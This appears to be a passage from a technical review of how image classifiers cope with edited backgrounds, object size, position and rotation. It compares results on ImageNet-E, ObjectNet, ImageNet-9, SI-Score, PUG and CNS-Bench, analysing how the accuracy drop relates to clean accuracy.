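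In the fourth operation, the mask $M$ is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere. If $x^o$ is the noisy original and $x^b$ the newly drawn background, the blended picture is

$$x = M \odot x^o + (1-M) \odot x^b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Because the animal is present at every step, the diffusion model can fit the new background around it.

Three more background edits use the same method or a simple variation. The adversarial background replaces the complexity measure with a classifier's loss, so the diffusion model draws a background that makes the classifier less confident in the right answer. Another edit gives the animal a random background from elsewhere in ImageNet. The last sets $\lambda$ to 0 as a control, which adds noise and removes it without guiding the image toward any change.

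To change an animal's size, position or direction, Li and colleagues first remove it. An inpainting network fills the hole with plausible background. They then move each of the animal's pixels. For a change of size by a factor $s$, a pixel at $(p_x, p_y)$ goes to

$$\left(s\,p_x + (1-s)\,c_x,\;\; s\,p_y + (1-s)\,c_y\right)$$

where $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the animal. The centre stays where it was and everything else moves towards it or away from it. A position edit shifts all the pixels by the same random amount, within limits that keep the animal in the frame. A direction edit rotates them by a random angle. The diffusion model then blends the animal into the filled-in background, starting from 25 steps' worth of noise.

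The animal appears at four sizes. In one, it is as large as the frame allows, and in the others it covers 10%, 8% or 5% of the picture. The position edits all start from the 5% version, because an animal that fills the frame leaves no room to move it.

### Do the edits change anything else?

A fall in accuracy is evidence about attributes only if the editing process itself has little effect on accuracy. The $\lambda = 0$ control lowers the accuracy of the 14 standard networks by 1.3 points on average, with a range of 0.7 to 2.1. Li and colleagues call this negligible next to the effect of the real edits, which is fair for the edits with larger effects. It is less fair for the plainer background, which lowers accuracy by 5.9 points on average, because redrawing alone could account for about a fifth of that drop.

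*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) sets a stricter limit, excluding any classifier whose number of correct answers changes by more than 8 in 800, or 1%, on images that check the effect of pasting. Only four of the 14 networks would meet a 1% limit on the ImageNet-E control: the two vision transformers, Swin-B, and ConvNeXt-B. However, subtracting each network's loss on the control from its loss on the busier background barely changes the relation with clean accuracy.

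The control also covers only the background edits. A matching control for the size edits would remove the animal and blend it back in at its original size and place. The enlarged animals are a partial substitute, since they go through the same removal and blending and reduce accuracy by only 1.8 points on average. But a small animal leaves much more of the inpainted area exposed than a large one does, so some of the loss on small animals could come from badly filled backgrounds.

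Li and colleagues also used the Fréchet inception distance to compare the edited pictures with ImageNet as a whole. The distance is 15.57 for the random-background edit and 34.99 for ImageNet-9, an earlier set made by cutting objects out and pasting them onto other backgrounds. For the size edit it is 32.59, compared with 50.64 for simple pasting. The size edit's higher distance than the random-background edit's doesn't necessarily mean poor editing, because pictures of animals that appear unusually small would differ from ImageNet even if every edit were perfect.

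This distance compares whole sets of images, so it can miss individual bad ones. Li and colleagues therefore ran two detectors that score single images by how much they resemble a network's training data. The scores for ImageNet-E largely overlapped those for ImageNet.

The last check on ImageNet-E involves batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages recorded during training. Corruption shifts those signals, so recomputing the averages from the test images usually improves accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNet-E, recomputing them barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy, which went from 79.34% to 79.33% on busier backgrounds and from 65.21% to 65.14% on moved animals. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set also barely changed, from 76.15% to 76.13%.

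These results make it unlikely that the edited pictures differ from photographs in some overall way, such as contrast or sharpness. They are weaker evidence against local flaws, such as an unnatural edge around a shrunken bird.

Inpainting can also make a test too easy. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that backgrounds still contain cues to the label after inpainting removes the object. In ImageNet-E, a shrunken robin keeps its original branch and leaves, so a model that relies on them can still use them to help classify the bird.

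### Clear photographs of animals

The same ResNet-50 scores 76.15% on the full ImageNet validation set and 92.69% on the unedited ImageNet-E photographs. Li and colleagues chose animals because they usually appear in nature without messy backgrounds, and left out classes such as stoves and mortarboards. Their diffusion model also generated poor images of people.

The pictures with masks also tend to be easy. Gao and colleagues started from an improved set of ImageNet labels, then corrected another 296 wrong labels and found 942 pictures with missing labels. Only 8.6% of their validation and test pictures contain more than one category, and the objects tend to be near the centre. A model therefore loses fewer points to wrong labels or to pictures with two reasonable answers.

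Clean accuracy on ImageNet-E is measured on 4,352 photographs, and the 14 networks score close together. Their accuracy ranges from 92.10% to 96.42%, a difference of 188 photographs, so small differences in clean accuracy between two networks mean little here.

### Results for 14 standard networks

The 14 networks are seven designs in two sizes each. Three of the designs are ResNet, DenseNet and the plain vision transformer (ViT). EfficientNets are convolutional networks built to a common plan at several scales, and ResNeSts are ResNets with an added mechanism for weighting features. Swin is a vision transformer that works mostly within small windows of the picture, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design ideas borrowed from transformers. The table lists the accuracy drop in points, and its last column averages all ten edits except the control.

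| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Busier background | Random background | Animal at 5% | 5%, moved | Rotated | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 92.10 | 9.00 | 12.43 | 21.55 | 26.53 | 23.64 | 14.98 |
| DenseNet-169 | 92.37 | 8.43 | 11.61 | 20.59 | 24.93 | 20.68 | 13.91 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.69 | 13.35 | 13.34 | 21.26 | 26.46 | 25.12 | 15.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.85 | 10.71 | 15.64 | 23.28 | 27.91 | 19.11 | 16.12 |
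| ResNet-101 | 94.00 | 11.62 | 13.57 | 20.65 | 25.85 | 24.42 | 15.21 |
| ViT-S | 94.14 | 8.98 | 13.06 | 17.37 | 22.86 | 17.13 | 13.17 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 94.97 | 8.40 | 12.92 | 21.36 | 24.98 | 17.24 | 14.09 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 95.38 | 8.98 | 11.28 | 18.03 | 21.37 | 17.32 | 12.57 |
| ViT-B | 95.38 | 8.43 | 10.98 | 14.51 | 18.82 | 14.95 | 11.05 |
| ResNeSt-101 | 95.54 | 6.65 | 10.40 | 15.44 | 19.11 | 14.31 | 10.64 |
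| Swin-B | 95.96 | 6.23 | 8.25 | 12.34 | 15.38 | 12.60 | 8.99 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 96.07 | 6.26 | 7.93 | 12.76 | 15.71 | 15.78 | 9.32 |
| Swin-S | 96.21 | 7.33 | 9.31 | 14.16 | 17.35 | 13.42 | 10.20 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42 | 4.86 | 6.04 | 9.47 | 12.40 | 13.01 | 7.26 |

ResNet-50 loses 15.72 accuracy points on average and ConvNeXt-B loses 7.26. ConvNeXt-B has the smallest loss in every column but one.

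Li and colleagues report in their abstract that a small change in the background, by which they mean the busier background, lowers accuracy by 9.23 points on average. The 14 networks in the table lose only 8.5 points on average. Adding the two CLIP models from the same published table raises the average to 9.1, so the abstract's figure probably includes CLIP, though it still doesn't match exactly.

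The correlation between clean accuracy and the average drop, calculated here from the published table, is −0.87. Each extra point of clean accuracy is associated with a drop about 1.6 points smaller. In 78 of the 90 pairs of networks with different clean accuracies, the more accurate network has the smaller drop.

Across the 14 networks tested on edited animal images, clean accuracy accounts for about 76% of the variation in the average accuracy drop. On corrupted images, it accounted for only about half of the variation in the drop among a larger and older group of standard models. The drop therefore seems to follow clean accuracy at least as closely for edited animals as for corrupted images, but the two results come from different networks and different photographs, and 14 networks is a small sample. The usual 95% interval for the correlation among the 14 runs from about −0.63 to −0.96,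 and it assumes that the networks are independent, which pairs from the same family are not.

The trend also comes mostly from newer designs. The correlation between clean accuracy and average drop is only −0.26 among the six ResNets, DenseNets and EfficientNets, all designed before 2020, and −0.87 among the eight later networks. On corrupted images, too, the smallest drops appeared only among the strongest networks. Newer networks differ from older ones in both training and design, and either could reduce the drop without clean accuracy being the cause.

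Network size may matter separately from accuracy. In all seven families, the larger network has the smaller average drop in accuracy when images are edited, and in six of them it also has the higher clean accuracy. In the seventh, Swin-B classifies 11 fewer unedited photographs correctly than the smaller Swin-S, but its average drop is 1.2 points smaller. Li and colleagues expect even deeper and wider networks to do better.

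Small gaps in the table are not reliable evidence that one design copes better than another. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues list a second ViT-S with a slightly higher clean accuracy than the first, 94.74%, but a larger average drop, 14.61 points instead of 13.17. They average every result over five runs, but that doesn't remove differences between separately trained copies of a network.

### Which changes follow clean accuracy most closely?

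The following averages and correlations are calculated here from the same published results.

| Edit | Average drop (points) | Correlation with clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control ($\lambda = 0$) | 1.3 | −0.37 |
| Plainer background | 5.9 | −0.64 |
| Busier background | 8.5 | −0.72 |
| Random background | 11.2 | −0.76 |
| Adversarial background | 26.4 | −0.76 |
| Animal as large as possible | 1.8 | −0.74 |
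| Animal at 10% | 5.3 | −0.88 |
| Animal at 8% | 8.1 | −0.89 |
| Animal at 5% | 17.3 | −0.85 |
| Animal at 5%, moved | 21.4 | −0.88 |
| Rotated animal | 17.8 | −0.86 |

All ten edits follow the same pattern, but the drop is less closely related to clean accuracy for backgrounds than for small, moved or rotated animals. Clean accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in the loss from a busier background and nearly three quarters for animals at 5%. This difference is plausible because a network can score well on ordinary photographs while relying partly on the background, but it is uncertain with so few networks. The 95% interval for the busier background's correlation runs from about −0.31 to −0.90, which includes every other correlation in the table.

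Even a plainer background lowers accuracy, which suggests that an animal is not always easier to recognise when the background has less detail. Part of the drop may come from losing leaves or water that had helped the network, and part comes from the redrawing itself.

The effect of a new background also depends strongly on what it shows. ResNet-50 loses 13.3 points of accuracy with random ImageNet backgrounds but 35.5 with a leopard pattern. Its largest loss for any class is 47 points, for black widow spiders. Li and colleagues note that classes with thin limbs or tentacles and simple backgrounds lose the most accuracy, while squirrel monkeys, which already appear among busy foliage, lose much less.

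Accuracy falls by 21.4 points when the animal is moved, more than for any other edit except adversarial backgrounds, but the moved animals are also shrunk to 5% of the picture. Shrinking alone lowers accuracy by 17.3 points, so moving them adds only about 4.1. This added drop tends to be smaller for more accurate networks, with a correlation of −0.80. Because both edits shrink the animal, the average over ten edits counts the effect of small size twice.

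As with corruptions, the average depends on which edits are included. Four of the ten edits change the background and four change the size. The adversarial background alone accounts for about a fifth of the total drop, but someone designing a classifier for wildlife cameras might not care about it.

### A trend line for small animals

All 14 networks have accuracy above 92% before the edits. Accuracy this close to 100% can by itself make the drop in percentage points smaller, so the probit scale is useful here too.

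For animals at 5% of the picture, a straight line fitted here to the 14 networks is

$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_2) \approx 1.30\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_1) - 1.35$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.86. The fit on ordinary axes is nearly as good, with an $R^2$ of 0.84. Miller and colleagues found that the probit scale helps most when accuracies cover a wide range, and the range here is narrow.

If the fitted line had a slope of exactly 1, shrinking the animal would lower every network's accuracy by the same amount on the probit scale. A slope above 1 means that this drop gets smaller as clean accuracy rises, because accuracy improves more on small animals than on ordinary ones. The table compares the fitted line with a line of slope 1 through the same average point.

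| Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 5%, slope 1.30 | Drop (points) | Accuracy at 5%, slope 1 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 68.5% | 23.5 | 70.7% | 21.3 |
| 94% | 75.0% | 19.0 | 75.7% | 18.3 |
| 96% | 82.4% | 13.6 | 81.4% | 14.6 |

As accuracy rises from 92% to 96%, the fitted drop shrinks by 9.9 points. It would shrink by 6.6 points even with a slope of 1, which means that every network loses the same amount on the probit scale. That accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, and only the remaining third suggests that more accurate networks also handle small animals better.

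That third is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about 1.0 to 1.6, so the results from these networks are compatible with a slope of 1.

Shrinking the animals makes the task harder for all 14 networks, as the fitted line's offset of −1.35 shows. The line would put a network with 50% clean accuracy at about 9% on small animals, though a network that bad is far outside the range of the data. Unlike in the two-class theory, the slope therefore doesn't mean that small animals are easier to recognise.

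A network's distance from the line is its effective robustness to small animals. ConvNeXt-B is 2.9 points above the line, and EfficientNet-B3 is 4.9 points below it, the farthest of the 14 networks. Most of the others are within two points of it.

A straight line would be harder to justify for the background edits, because *Accuracy on the Curve* reports curved relations. The fourteen networks are all within 4.3 points of each other, which is too narrow a range to show a curve if there is one.

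### Noisy Student and other ways of training

Networks trained with a method called Noisy Student lose the least accuracy on ImageNet-E. In this method, a trained network labels a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and a new network learns from both these and ImageNet, with random disturbances during training to make the task harder. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of EfficientNet trained this way, the largest being L2.

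| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop, busier background | Drop, animal at 5% | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.85 | 10.71 | 23.28 | 16.12 |
| B0, Noisy Student | 94.30 | 10.51 | 22.96 | 16.07 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 97.10 | 7.20 | 14.13 | 10.16 |
| B7, Noisy Student | 97.38 | 6.10 | 10.67 | 8.06 |
| L2, Noisy Student, 475-pixel input | 97.84 | 4.51 | 5.50 | 5.30 |
| L2, Noisy Student, 800-pixel input | 97.63 | 4.06 | 5.01 | 4.85 |

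L2 loses 4.85 points on average, a third less than ConvNeXt-B. When the animal fills 5% of the picture, L2 still gets 92.6% right, about the same as ResNet-50 on the unedited photographs. That is about 3.5 points better than the 89.1% the trend line predicts for a network with L2's clean accuracy, although this prediction extrapolates beyond the 14 networks.

The results don't show how much of this comes from Noisy Student and how much from L2's size, because they include no L2 trained without Noisy Student. On the small B0 network, Noisy Student raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and left the average drop almost unchanged. On B7, it raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points but reduced the drop by 2.1 points. Extra photographs may help only a network large enough to learn from them.

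Li and colleagues conclude that input size makes little difference. Enlarging L2's input from 475 to 800 pixels reduced its drop on animals at 5% by only half a point, even though each animal then covers more pixels.

EfficientNet-B7 is an exception to the general trend. It is more accurate than ConvNeXt-B on the unedited photographs but has a larger average drop, 10.16 points compared with 7.26. All the EfficientNets in the two tables except L2 are also below the trend line for small animals. Either the design or the usual way of training it may cause some weakness with small objects.

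Three other versions of ViT-B also fit the trend well, though it was calculated only from the 14 standard networks. The versions Li and colleagues tested were trained first on images without labels and then on ImageNet's labels. In the first stage, MAE and SimMIM learned to fill in missing patches of an image, and MoCo v3 learned to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same image. Their clean accuracies are 96.12%, 96.14% and 95.70%, compared with 95.38% for the ordinary ViT-B, and their average drops are 9.05, 9.82 and 10.35 points, compared with 11.05. Each drop is within a point of what the trend predicts from the model's clean accuracy.

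### Does the trend hold for other photographs?

Animals are a narrow choice, so Li and colleagues also edited 10,919 ImageNet-S images from 919 classes, which include vehicles, tools and household goods. They made only two edits to each image, one that changed the background and one that shrank the object to 5%.

Clean accuracy is lower on this wider set and varies more between networks, from 86.60% for DenseNet-121 to 94.12% for ViT-B. The 14 networks' average accuracy falls by 11.4 points with the background edit and 21.3 with the size edit, about 3 and 4 points more than on animals. Messier scenes are a likely reason. Poorer editing could be another, since the diffusion model handles some other subjects badly, which is partly why Li and colleagues limited the main dataset to animals.

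More accurate networks again lose less accuracy on the edited images. The correlation between clean accuracy and the accuracy drop, calculated for this report, is −0.65 for the background edit and −0.78 for the size edit. Both are slightly weaker than on the animals alone (−0.72 and −0.85), and clean accuracy again predicts the background drop less well than the size drop.

The probit slope for small objects falls from 1.30 on the animals to 1.10 on the wider set, with an $R^2$ of 0.84. These results are consistent with a slope of 1, which further supports the view that better networks lose fewer points when objects are small mainly because they are more accurate in general.

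In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) repeated the background edits on 1,000 images from 500 classes and got very different results. Seven networks lost only 2.2 points with plainer backgrounds, 2.5 with busier ones and 7.5 with adversarial ones. ResNet-50 lost 3.1 points with the busier backgrounds, compared with 13.35 on ImageNet-E.

The choice of pictures probably explains most of this. Malik and colleagues began with photographs that a group of seven networks usually classified correctly, kept those with a clear boundary between object and background, and tested the same seven networks on them. The networks average 97.7% on the unedited pictures, and they can presumably still recognise such easy objects after large changes to the background. Figures such as 8.5 or 9.23 points therefore depend on the choice of photographs as much as on the networks.

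Selecting pictures this way also removes most of the differences in clean accuracy, so the results are a poor test of the trend. The correlation between clean accuracy and the loss from busier backgrounds is −0.78 across the seven networks, but it depends heavily on one very small vision transformer, which is the least accurate and loses the most. Without it, the correlation is about −0.3.

Malik and colleagues also object to how ImageNet-E guides its backgrounds. The Fourier measure can make a background busier or plainer, but it can't specify snow, a beach or a kitchen. The $\lambda$ edits mostly test whether a network can pick out an animal against a background with more or less texture. Only the random-background edit puts the animal in a place where it may not belong. On that edit, ConvNeXt-B loses 6.0 points and EfficientNet-B0 loses 15.6.

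## Do other tests of background, pose and size agree?

In most other tests, ImageNet models with higher clean accuracy also recognise more objects in unfamiliar settings. The trend holds for photographs of household objects in odd positions and for objects pasted onto new backgrounds. There is less evidence that more accurate models also lose less accuracy in these settings. Some tests compare only one or two networks, and in one test, networks with similar clean accuracy responded differently to an object's size or position.

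### Household objects at odd angles

ObjectNet consists of unedited photographs, so it avoids the pasting and redrawing that complicate ImageNet-E. Barbu and colleagues paid people online to photograph household objects with a phone app, using varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes, and its licence forbids fine-tuning models on it. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) reported that the leading networks of the time were about 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

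Clean accuracy still predicts which standard models do best on ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues compared each model's ObjectNet accuracy with its accuracy on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 classes. On the logit scale, a straight line fitted to the standard models has an $r^2$ of 0.95. The $r^2$ for corrupted images was about 0.87, but that fit used ordinary axes and all 1,000 classes, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the trend for odd angles and backgrounds seems at least as tight as the one for corruptions.

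The link is weaker among models trained in more varied ways. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2021) tested 39 models, including some that learned without labels and some pretrained on much larger datasets. It measured how closely the models' ranking on ImageNet matched their ranking on each of the other tests, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

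| Test | Rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs collected like ImageNet's) | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 |
| ImageNet video frames | 0.88 |
| YouTube video frames | 0.85 |
| ObjectNet | 0.84 |

ObjectNet's 0.84 is still a strong correlation, though it ties for the lowest of the eight tests. With only 39 models, the difference between 0.84 and 0.93 is suggestive but not conclusive. Accuracy on ImageNet-C predicts the ObjectNet ranking about as well as clean accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.83, so a corruption test adds little to clean accuracy for judging how models handle odd angles.

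Larger networks and more training data help on both tests. Djolonga and colleagues pretrained a large ResNet on 13 million pictures instead of about 1 million, and for ten times as many steps. This reduced its errors by 25% on ObjectNet and 39% on ImageNet-C. These reductions are relative, and ObjectNet starts with a high error rate, so the two gains could be closer in percentage points. Longer training on only the smaller collection slightly increased ObjectNet errors.

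### How much of the loss comes from clutter?

ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in several ways at once. ImageNet pictures often show one object close up, while ObjectNet pictures usually contain several objects, and the labelled one may be small or partly hidden. A network that identifies the table instead of the teapot on it is marked wrong, even if it would recognise the teapot by itself.

Borji tested this by drawing a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs from the 113 shared classes. Six networks, from AlexNet to Inception-v3, then classified only the contents of the box. Their accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher than when Borji ran them on whole photographs. It was only 10 to 15 points higher than the whole-photograph results that Barbu and colleagues had published, probably because the two teams prepared the images differently. The 20 to 30 point gain is the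 fairer estimate of cropping's effect, because the same code produced both results.

For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Safety pins were among the easiest objects even without a box, and Borji noticed that the photographs usually show a single pin held in someone's hand.

Even so, cropping doesn't close the gap. If it recovers 10 to 15 of the 40 to 45 points originally lost, 25 to 35 remain. Borji estimates that even with 25 points added, the best published results would be below ImageNet accuracy. Cropping removes most of the clutter and makes the object larger and more central, but it doesn't change the angle or viewpoint. The rest of the loss may therefore come largely from unusual poses, although some of the photographs are hard for people too.

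Image size also matters. Networks usually train on random crops but are tested on a central crop, so objects appear at different sizes in training and testing. Djolonga and colleagues tested networks at eight image sizes and also fine-tuned them on the kind of crop used in testing. For most networks, these adjustments barely changed ImageNet accuracy but raised ObjectNet accuracy substantially. In Taori and colleagues' results, a similar adjustment lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images.

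Some of the scatter around the ObjectNet trend could therefore come from how researchers crop and resize the pictures. The reported gains are optimistic because Djolonga and colleagues used the ObjectNet results to choose the best size, which nobody would know in advance in practice.

### Swapping the background

ObjectNet can't isolate the effect of the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did so in *Noise or Signal* by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto others. Their test, ImageNet-9, sorts ImageNet classes into nine broad groups: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. It counts only mistakes between groups, so mistaking one breed of dog for another isn't an error.

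In one version, each object gets a background from another picture of the same group. In another, it gets a background from a randomly chosen group. The difference in accuracy is the background gap:

$$gap(f) = acc_{same}(f) - acc_{random}(f)$$

Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so rough edges should affect them about equally. That makes pictures with a new background from the same group a better control than unedited pictures. A ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 96.2% on unedited pictures to 82.3% with a same-group background and 76.3% with a random one. More than two thirds of the total loss already occurs with the same-group background.

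Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet and five trained only on its pictures of the nine groups. The last column of the table gives the gap on the probit scale, calculated from their results.

| Training, with ImageNet accuracy where it applies | Unedited (%) | Background alone (%) | Same-group background (%) | Random background (%) | Gap (points) | Gap (probit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
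| ImageNet (67.9%) | 91.0 | 15.7 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet (77.2%) | 95.6 | 11.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet (77.6%) | 96.2 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet (78.5%) | 95.8 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet (80.0%) | 96.8 | 20.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 | 0.30 |
| Nine groups | 86.7 | 41.5 | 76.2 | 54.2 | 22.0 | 0.61 |
| Nine groups | 95.7 | 43.6 | 86.7 | 69.4 | 17.3 | 0.61 |
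| Nine groups | 96.3 | 43.6 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 0.58 |
| Nine groups | 97.2 | 45.1 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 12.6 | 0.54 |
| Nine groups | 97.6 | 45.7 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 13.0 | 0.57 |

On random backgrounds, more accurate networks classify more objects correctly and usually lose fewer percentage points of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues conclude that better models are increasingly robust to background changes. They also found that better models classify more pictures correctly from the background alone. These findings are compatible because a network can learn more about typical backgrounds and still give the object more weight when one is present.

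Among the networks trained on the nine groups, the gap falls from 22 points to 13, but in the probit column it falls only from 0.61 to 0.57. Most of the improvement is therefore what we would expect from higher accuracy on pasted pictures in general. Similarly, higher clean accuracy by itself accounted for about two thirds of the reduction in the accuracy drop for small animals in ImageNet-E.

The three most accurate of the five ImageNet-trained networks have smaller probit gaps than the other two, though five networks provide only weak evidence. The correlation between their ImageNet accuracy and the gap in points is −0.76, but it weakens to −0.34 without MobileNet-v3, the small network at the top of the table.

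Training can also change the gap while accuracy stays almost the same. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gets 96.2% of the unedited pictures right and has a gap of 6.0 points, while the one trained on the nine groups gets 96.3% right and has a gap of 14.3 points. Xiao and colleagues thought that ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of pictures might explain the difference. But dividing the nine groups into 144 classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more pictures had no noticeable effect. They leave the cause as an open question.

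Carefully chosen backgrounds cause many more errors than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's group. One background from the insect group made the classifier label about half of the objects from other groups as insects. These worst cases show that the weakness exists, but they are weak evidence of how the classifier performs on ordinary photographs.

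### Size, position and rotation

Researchers can also use cutting and pasting to vary the object while keeping the background the same. Djolonga and colleagues did this with SI-Score, a set of 611,608 pictures made by pasting 614 cut-out objects in 62 ImageNet classes onto backgrounds without prominent objects. One part varies the object's size from 1% to 100% of the picture. Another moves an object that covers 20% of the picture to 441 positions, and a third rotates objects in steps of 20 degrees.

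They tested a ResNet-50 and a much larger ResNet, each pretrained on between 1.3 million and 13 million pictures. Instead of the accuracy drop, they reported accuracy as a share of the network's best accuracy on that part of the test. These are the results with the smallest pretraining set:

| Object | ResNet-50 (% of best) | Larger ResNet (% of best) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers 10% of the picture | 40 | 47 |
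| Covers 20% | 59 | 69 |
| Covers 50% | 79 | 88 |
| Rotated by 20° | 83 | 84 |
| Rotated by 60° | 62 | 60 |
| Rotated by 100° | 53 | 51 |
| Rotated by 140° | 53 | 47 |
| Upside down | 65 | 63 |

The larger network handles small objects better, but not strongly rotated ones. More pretraining data made the performance of both networks more even across object sizes, positions and angles, especially for the larger network. Djolonga and colleagues conclude that larger networks trained on more data become less sensitive to all three changes. The table suggests that a larger network may help with rotation only when it is trained on enough data.

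This is only indirect evidence about clean accuracy. Djolonga and colleagues varied network size and training data, which they note improve robustness far more than ImageNet accuracy. Two networks with similar ImageNet accuracy can therefore differ noticeably in how they handle an object near the edge of the frame.

In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) looked for such differences among models with similar ImageNet accuracy. Vision transformers kept more of their accuracy than ResNets when the object was close to the edge of the image, possibly because convolutional networks add a border of zeros around the image, which their filters pick up near the edges.

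Another test compared two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one with batch normalisation and one with group normalisation, which normalises each picture independently of the others. The network with group normalisation did better on small objects and the other did better on objects covering at least 40% of the picture, so which one is more accurate depends on how close the camera is to the object.

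CLIP is the clearest exception to the trend. Yung and colleagues found that its accuracy was slightly steadier as the object moved around the frame than that of an ordinary ResNet-50, which was more than 10 points more accurate on ImageNet. However, they measured steadiness relative to each model's own best accuracy, so the result doesn't show that CLIP recognised more of the moved objects than the ResNet did.

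In the position test, some objects near the edge of the frame are only a quarter visible, so lower accuracy there could come from missing parts as well as from position. This is less of a concern because Djolonga and colleagues got similar results after removing pictures that showed less than half, or less than three quarters, of the object. Pasted objects could also look unnatural in ways that affect some networks more than others. The 600,000 pictures show only 614 different objects, so they are weaker evidence about objects in general than their number suggests.

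### Clothes and computer-rendered animals

Researchers usually have to choose between realistic pictures and control over what changes. ImageNet-X, by Idrissi and colleagues, keeps the pictures realistic by labeling what varies in existing ImageNet photographs. This avoids editing flaws, but researchers can't compare the same object before and after a change.

DeepFashion Remixed also uses real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues, who made ImageNet-R as well, built it from photographs of clothing that were already labelled for size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden. They trained networks on 48,000 photographs, each showing a medium-sized, partly hidden garment from the side or back, without zoom. Eight test sets each change one of these conditions, for example by using photographs where the garment is small or seen from the front.

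The labels come from *DeepFashion2* (2019), which counts a garment as heavily hidden if more than half of its marked points, such as the corners of a collar, are out of view. Only 15% of the garments in it appear from the side or back, while 78% appear from the front. The networks therefore train on an uncommon view and are tested on the common one, the reverse of what most people worry about.

DeepFashion Remixed can't directly extend the trend for ImageNet classifiers, because networks have to learn its clothing labels from its own training set. The natural baseline is accuracy on ordinary pictures from the same collection. The dataset also doesn't separate its changes perfectly. One viewpoint shows clothes that nobody is wearing, and a shirt lying flat has a different shape from a shirt on a person.

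Rendering gives much tighter control. Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023), in *PUG*, made pictures with the Unreal Engine, software for building video games. Their PUG: Animals set combines 70 animals with 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles, for 215,040 pictures in total. Each animal is the same three-dimensional model every time, so if a network recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum, with the other settings unchanged, the background must have caused the failure.

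A ResNet-50 trained on these animals with 50 of the backgrounds got over 99% of the training pictures right, but only 80% of the pictures with the other 14 backgrounds. With 30 training backgrounds, accuracy on the rest was much lower. Showing some of the animals on every background also lowered accuracy, possibly because the network learned to associate those backgrounds with those animals.

The results for size were different. A network trained on medium-sized animals also recognised small and large ones well, while a network trained only on small animals did worse on medium and large ones. The experiment clearly shows background dependence, but it used one type of network trained on rendered animals, so it can't show whether higher ImageNet accuracy reduces that dependence.

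A companion set, PUG: ImageNet, suits ordinary classifiers better. It has 88,328 rendered pictures from 151 ImageNet classes and changes the background, size, orientation, texture or lighting one at a time. The main risk is that a network fails because a rendered object looks artificial, especially at sizes or angles that make the rendering more obvious.

### Weather and style at different strengths

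Most of these tests use a fixed set of changes, but real snow ranges from a few flakes to a blizzard. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to vary the strength of changes gradually. They point out that earlier tests made with diffusion models, including ImageNet-D, treat a change as either present or absent.

CNS-Bench has six kinds of bad weather, such as snow and fog, and eight styles, such as cartoons and paintings. Like ImageNet-9, it leaves the object's size and pose largely unchanged. It is relevant here because snow or a sandstorm changes the object's surroundings, and because it shows whether a ranking depends on how strong the change is.

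For each class and each change, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights that push the diffusion model towards, say, a fox in heavy snow. They then added a multiple $s$ of these weights to the model's own weights $\theta$:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{extra}$$

At $s = 0$ the model draws an ordinary fox, and at $s = 2.5$ the snow is heaviest. The extra weights are inactive during the first quarter of drawing, when the model determines the layout, so the fox stays in about the same place.

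Strong changes can make the object unrecognisable, so Dünkel and colleagues ran four automatic checks and removed any picture that failed at least two. People judged only 1% of a sample of 300 remaining pictures to show the wrong class or no clear class. The final set has 32,028 scenes at each of six strengths. This is fewer than half of the pictures generated, and the remaining scenes are probably easier than average.

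A plain vision transformer beats the other networks on mildly painted pictures but does worse than them on strongly painted ones. For the cartoon style, the ranking is the same at every strength. The choice between two networks can therefore depend on how severe a change one expects, which a single average across strengths would not show.

Their tables also allow a check of the main trend across 16 networks trained only on ImageNet's labelled pictures. When the changes are strongest, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on the changed pictures and −0.86 with the drop in accuracy, so more accurate networks also tend to lose less accuracy.

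| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy without change (%) | Accuracy at greatest strength (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.5 | 90 | 72 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.4 | 91 | 75 |
| Plain vision transformer | 76.8 | 87 | 69 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 91 | 72 |
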